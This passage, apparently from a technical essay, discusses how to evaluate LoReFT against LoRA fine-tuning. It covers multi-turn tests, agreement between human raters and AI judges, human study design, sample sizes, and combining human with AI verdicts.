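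The experiment would be a good test of ReFT and LoRA, though it includes neither. CLAS can change its strength at every token, whereas LoReFT would have to set up both changes of direction in advance, from the prompt. If a LoReFT model passed, that would be good evidence that attention can carry detailed instructions into a long answer.

### Later turns

The simplest multi-turn test is to give a lasting instruction in the first turn, such as keeping every answer under 100 words, and check whether the model still follows it after two unrelated requests. MT-Bench has a follow-up request for each question, but Wu and colleagues apparently used only the first turn when they compared RED with LoRA. The comparisons in *ReFT* and the two 2026 papers don't cover a second turn either.

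A fair test would need two versions. In one, both models continue from the same scripted earlier answers, so a difference in the third turn can't come from a better first answer. In the other, each model continues from its own answers, as it would with a real user. The tester should also state whether the program stores hidden states between turns, since that changes which token positions have LoReFT's edits.

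To see whether one-turn scores predict later ones, compare how much each method changes between turns:

change in the gap = (LoReFT₃ − LoReFT₁) − (LoRA₃ − LoRA₁)

The subscripts are turn numbers. Suppose LoReFT's compliance fell from 70% in the first turn to 55% in the third, while LoRA's fell from 68% to 62% (invented figures). LoReFT would lead by 2 points in the first turn and trail by 7 in the third, a change of −9 points. Detecting a change of 5 points with 80% probability takes about 3,100 conversations if compliance is near 50% and the four scores (two methods in two turns) are independent. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, half as many conversations are enough.

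A high correlation between one-turn and multi-turn scores across many ordinary chat models would not show that LoReFT's one-turn scores predict its multi-turn scores. Nearly all such models apply what they learned in fine-tuning at every token, while LoReFT edits only the representations of prompt tokens. The correlation could hold for those models even if LoReFT did worse in later turns.

### Measuring the fading directly

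Fading can also be measured without generating new answers. An evaluator can run the original and tuned models on a long reference answer and record how much more probability the tuned model assigns to each successive token. This advantage will probably shrink along the answer for every method, because the preceding text increasingly reveals the style. The evaluator can then check whether LoReFT's advantage shrinks faster than LoRA's. Stanford has released LoReFT weights, so the test needs only a LoRA trained on the same data and a modest amount of computing.

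If LoReFT does fade faster, a second experiment could identify the cause. It would retrain LoReFT with the same number of parameters but apply the edits at every token, including the generated ones. If the deficit on long answers disappeared, the cause would be the limited set of positions edited before. If it remained, the method probably has too little capacity for the task, and the next step would be to try a larger rank.

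Tests of what a model retains after fine-tuning need a similar control. A method that teaches a model less will usually also make it forget less, so LoRA and LoReFT models should be compared when their instruction-following scores are equal. Both should be evaluated on the same tests with answer keys as the untuned model, and the results should be reported separately for each ability, because a loss in arithmetic and a gain in truthfulness can cancel out in an average.

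## What human evaluation could show

The most direct way to check the claim would be to show people LoReFT's answers beside LoRA's. A brief search found no study that did this with general instructions, and neither Wu and colleagues nor *ReFT* used human raters for instruction following. However, studies in which people rated the output of related methods give some idea of what a human comparison might find.

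### The nearest human studies

The closest human evaluation comes from a Fudan team that shares several authors with RED. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues taught Llama-2 7B the difference between better and worse answers in UltraFeedback. They recorded how the model's hidden states differed between the two, then trained a final model to shift its hidden states toward those for better answers. They call the method RAHF and tested two versions, one that learns the difference with a single model and one that uses two models.

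Six volunteers compared 100 dialogues each. They saw two answers labelled A and B and chose the more helpful, truthful and harmless one, or called them similar. The rival methods were DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, HIR, which turns the feedback into instructions, and PPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GPT-4 had also compared each model with text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval 1.0. From those win rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts how each pair should fare head to head:

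| Comparison | Win, tie, loss (%) | Human score, ties as half | Score predicted from GPT-4's win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF (one model) against DPO | 41, 38, 21 | 60.0 | 57.6 |
| RAHF (two models) against DPO | 35, 43, 22 | 56.5 | 56.6 |
| RAHF (one model) against HIR | 79, 19, 2 | 88.5 | 81.1 |
| RAHF (two models) against HIR | 74, 21, 5 | 84.5 | 80.5 |
| RAHF (one model) against PPO | 88, 11, 1 | 93.5 | 89.6 |
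| RAHF (two models) against PPO | 88, 9, 3 | 92.5 | 89.2 |

These results support using GPT-4 as a judge. People and GPT-4 chose the same winner in every comparison, and the prediction was off by at most 2.4 points in the two close comparisons with DPO. Those two results are also the least certain. If the 600 verdicts were spread evenly over the six rows, the 95% intervals are 52.5 to 67.5 for the first row and 49.2 to 63.8 for the second.

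However, the study doesn't compare representation editing with LoRA. Liu and colleagues stored RAHF's changes in a rank-8 LoRA and trained DPO with a rank-16 LoRA, so the two methods change the same part of the model but were trained to do different things.

*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study of a simpler method, which adds a fixed direction to the hidden states to give a text an emotional tone. Its 190 participants gave over 7,000 ratings of emotion and comprehensibility. Human and automatic quality ratings had an average correlation of 0.776, but individual correlations ranged from 0.157 to 0.985. With stronger steering towards anger, people's anger ratings rose from 0.91 to 3.10 out of 7, but the automatic emotion classifier mostly detected disgust. The study did not include a LoRA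 model, and people rated the tone of the texts, not whether they followed a request.

In another steering paper, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), one person checked an AI judge's labels and found 94% of them accurate. Those labels recorded whether a concept was present in a text, which is much easier to judge than which of two reasonable answers is better.

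### Agreement on single verdicts and on rankings

An AI judge can agree with people about individual pairs of answers, or about which models are better overall. Han and Kim (2026) measured both with current models in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They had five AI judges re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests among nine systems. One visitor had already voted on each contest.

The table gives Cohen's kappa for single verdicts, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kendall's tau compares the judge's ranking of the nine systems with the human ranking, and is 1 if they are identical. The last column covers the 23 pairs of systems for which the human votes established a winner. It shows how often the judge picked the same winner when its own verdicts also established one.

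| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Correct winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

Agreement on single verdicts was low for every judge, partly because Han and Kim dropped contests that visitors had called ties but let the judges declare ties, which the judges did 12 to 22% of the time. Another reason is that people disagree with one another. In *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following, annotators agreed with each other 67.0% of the time. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the Arena team, which found that when twelve judges were unanimous, the visitor agreed with them only 60.6% of the time.

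A judge that often disagrees with people on single prompts can still rank two methods correctly if its error rate is the same whichever method people prefer. Suppose people prefer LoReFT's answer to LoRA's on 60% of prompts, and the judge matches them 65% of the time in both cases. The judge then prefers LoReFT on 53% of prompts, so it picks the right winner but understates the margin. If the judge instead matches people 60% of the time when they prefer LoReFT and 70% of the time when they prefer LoRA, overall agreement is nearly the same, at 64%, but LoReFT gets 48% and loses. An agreement rate is therefore of little use here unless it is broken down by which method people preferred.

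Correlation has a similar weakness, because an AI judge's ratings can rise and fall with people's without matching them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 AI judges. The ratings of 36 correlated with people's at 0.80 or more, but only 27 of those 36 also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

Adding a second AI judge doesn't settle the matter either. When Han and Kim required Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree, the pair was right on 22 of 23 comparisons, the same as each judge alone. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes, but the pair reached a conclusion on only eight of the 23. Without human votes, a researcher wouldn't know which case applied.

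### Why 38 varied models are a weak test

Length-controlled AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena is agreement about a ranking, and the ranking covers 38 models of very different quality. The formula for the Spearman correlation shows how little one close pair matters to it:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

With 38 models, the denominator is 54,834. Swapping two neighbours moves each by one place, so the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and the correlation falls from 1 to 0.9998. Even if the judge reversed all 19 neighbouring pairs (first and second, third and fourth, and so on), the correlation would still be 0.996, which is higher than the one Dubois and colleagues report.

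In practice, automatic judges agree less with people when the systems being compared are close in quality. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) compared automatic rankings with Chatbot Arena and found that agreement fell in every setting when it included only systems with similar ratings. Research on search engines has found the same thing. In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), the rank correlation (tau) between AI and human rankings was 0.89 overall but 0.51 among the top 20 systems, and the AI assessor ranked one system fifth that people ranked 28th. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding systems of varied quality can raise the correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart.

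LoRA and LoReFT are a close pair by these standards. The 2024 win rates imply that LoReFT would win about 57% of direct comparisons. In the Arena data, with around 120 votes per pair, a system needed about 59% to count as the winner. So the evidence for even the two best judges in that study comes mostly from easier comparisons than this one.

### Did 1,000 examples beat Meta's chat models?

Human raters could probably check one result in *ReFT*. LoReFT with 1,000 training examples scores 81.91, above Llama-2 Chat 13B at 81.10 and far above Llama-2 Chat 7B at 71.40. This LoReFT model took 18 minutes to train, far less work than Meta put into its chat models.

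LoReFT's lead over the 13B model could be due to chance, since its interval runs from about −3.0 to +4.6 points. Its lead over the 7B model is 10.5 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 14.6, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But Fudan's LoRA and full fine-tuning also beat Llama-2 Chat 7B by more than nine points and roughly tie with the 13B model, so any explanation of the gap has to apply to Llama-2 models tuned on UltraFeedback in general, not only to LoReFT.

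The gain could be real. UltraFeedback's best answers come partly from models much stronger than Llama-2, and 1,000 good examples may be enough to bring out what a base model already knows. Meta also trained its chat models to be cautious, so they may lose points for refusals and warnings that users would also dislike. Some human evidence fits this reading. The volunteers' verdicts on RAHF and DPO show that people can agree with GPT-4 about which versions of Llama-2 7B are better. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, a model trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples won 71.0% of 425 human preferences, in line with the AI judges' verdicts.

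Alternatively, GPT-4 may have given higher scores to answers in the style of the training answers it had scored, and a model can learn that style without becoming more accurate. The human results above don't rule this out, because people may like the same style. The model that won 71.0% was trained on examples chosen only for their length.

Both readings are probably partly right, but the sources here include no human ratings of LoReFT against Llama-2 Chat that would show how far each one holds. Such ratings would be easy to collect because both sets of weights are public. The AlpacaEval scores imply that LoReFT should win about 64% of direct comparisons with Llama-2 Chat 7B, and about 100 human judgments would give an 80% chance of detecting a lead that large. The raters would also have to check facts to tell accuracy from style.

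### What raters reward and what they miss

Human preference is the right standard for whether people like an answer, but people share some of the judge's weaknesses. For example, they preferred longer answers in AlpacaEval's human data.

People prefer longer answers only up to a point. In the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), trained annotators compared Nvidia's model with GPT-4 Turbo and, in a separate question about length, judged 25.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers too long, against 20.1% of Nvidia's. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses that version of GPT-4 Turbo as its reference model, so an answer as long as the reference may already be longer than people want.

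Factual errors are harder for raters to judge. Liu and colleagues print several models' summaries of the website of a company called Lottadigital. The DPO, HIR and RAHF models describe an online lottery business, and the DPO model also mentions security certificates and two industry awards. The PPO model describes a marketing agency. They can't all be right, and since the models couldn't visit the site, perhaps none is. A volunteer who doesn't look the company up can judge the summaries only by how well informed they sound.

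The example that illustrates their rating screen has a subtler error. A user asks why exercise and healthier food haven't led to weight loss. The longer and more specific answer begins by suggesting that the user is "not eating enough calories to create a calorie deficit", which is backwards. Someone rating 100 dialogues could easily miss the mistake and choose that answer because its numbers look useful.

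Checking answers takes time and some expertise. *LFQA-E* (2024), a test set for judging long answers, used ten annotators who worked in the relevant subjects or had taken courses in them. They picked out the key information from a trusted reference text and looked for it in both answers, taking about seven minutes per comparison. The annotators in *HREF*, who only gave a preference, took about three minutes.

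### A direct comparison of LoReFT and LoRA

For the missing study, one laboratory should train LoReFT and LoRA on the same data, spend equal effort tuning each, and generate answers to prompts that neither tuning process used. Raters should then see one answer from each model, without the models' names. The laboratory should assign the labels A and B at random for each prompt, as in the rating instructions in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), so that raters can't learn which letter stands for which method.

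Raters should be able to declare a tie, and the wording of that option affects how often they choose it. Ties made up 4.9% of verdicts in *HREF*, 38 to 43% in the comparisons of RAHF with DPO, and 46.6% in Nvidia's study. Similar models will produce more ties, but some of this variation must come from differences in how the instructions defined a tie.

Two comparisons are needed to account for answer length. In the main one, both models answer as they normally would, because those are the answers users would see. In the second, every prompt asks for the same length, say about 150 words. This is safer than keeping only the pairs of answers that happen to be equally long, since those may come from unusual prompts. If LoReFT led only in the first comparison, length would be the likely reason.

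After choosing, raters should say separately whether each answer was too long and whether it did what the prompt asked. Specialists could fact-check a random subset of perhaps 200 pairs. If the specialists prefer a different method than the ordinary raters do on those pairs, the ordinary raters were probably responding to presentation.

Screening helps too. *HREF* gave 50 candidates ten pairs with an obvious better answer, required at least nine correct choices, and kept 16 people.

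### How many verdicts it takes

Two equally good methods should each score 50% in a direct comparison. For an equivalence test with a margin of δ, the number of comparisons needed for an 80% chance of passing is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × v / δ²

The first constant sets the 5% error rate at each end of the 90% interval. The second allows a 10% chance of failing at each end, or 20% in total. The variance v is 0.25 if there are no ties.

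| Aim | Comparisons | Time at 3 minutes each | Cost at $16 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a true score of 57% for LoReFT | about 400 | 20 hours | $320 |
| Show equivalence within 5 points | about 860 | 43 hours | $690 |
| Show equivalence within 3 points | about 2,400 | 120 hours | $1,920 |

The first row uses the standard formula for detecting a difference, and the time and pay come from *HREF*. A margin of 5 points is strict enough to be informative because it would exclude the 57% that the 2024 scores imply. Many published human checks are much smaller. With 150 prompts, as in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) rightly describes its check with three non-expert raters as a supplementary diagnostic, not a statistically powered evaluation.

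Ties reduce the variance. If 40% of verdicts are ties and each counts as half a win, v falls to 0.15 and about 510 comparisons are enough for the 5-point margin. But the margin becomes more lenient, because a score of 55% would then mean LoReFT won 58% of the comparisons that had a winner. The researchers should allow for this when they set the margin.

These figures assume one rating per prompt. Extra ratings of the same prompt reduce the noise from individual raters but not the variation between prompts. If each source accounts for half the variance, collecting three ratings per prompt would cut the number of prompts needed from 860 to about 570 but double the number of ratings to about 1,700. Collecting several ratings for a small subset of prompts is still worthwhile, to measure how much raters agree.

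The number of raters also matters. Suppose people differ in how much they like LoReFT's style, so that their individual scores for it have a true standard deviation of 5 points. If each rater judges 100 pairs, as in the RAHF study, these differences double the variance of the result, and the study needs twice as many comparisons for the same precision. If each rater judges ten pairs, the variance rises by only 9%.

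### Combining human and AI verdicts

AI verdicts cost almost nothing, so a team might have people judge a random sample of prompts and an AI judge all of them. The human sample then corrects the AI's average:

estimate = H + λ × (A_all − A_sample)

H is the human score on the sample, and the two A's are the AI's scores on all the prompts and on the sample. The term in brackets corrects for a sample whose prompts are unusually good or bad for LoReFT. The weight λ sets how much to rely on the AI for this correction. Any bias shared by both AI scores cancels, so the estimate stays centred on what people prefer.

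Suppose people judge 400 of 4,000 prompts and give LoReFT a win rate of 51%. The AI gives it 56% on the same 400 and 57% on all 4,000. With λ at 1, the estimate is 52%. But if the AI agrees with people on only 65% of prompts, this estimate has a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 2.5 points for the human verdicts alone, because giving the AI verdicts full weight adds more noise than it removes. The best λ here is about 0.3, the correlation between human and AI verdicts, which gives an estimate of 51.3% with a standard error of 2.4 points.

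With the best weight and unlimited AI verdicts, the share of human labels saved is the square of that correlation. For evenly split verdicts without ties, this gives:

| Agreement between AI and person | Correlation | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 9% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 85% | 0.7 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 81% |

Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that correcting a judge's verdicts can't save more than half the human labels when the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates. A current judge is far stronger than a tuned Llama-2 7B, so that limit needn't apply, but disagreement among people limits the saving even more. At the 67% agreement in *HREF*, even a second person's verdicts on every prompt would save only about 12% of the labels. The best kappa in the Arena study, 0.30, corresponds to a saving of about 9%, which would cut the 860 human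 comparisons to about 780 and save around $60.
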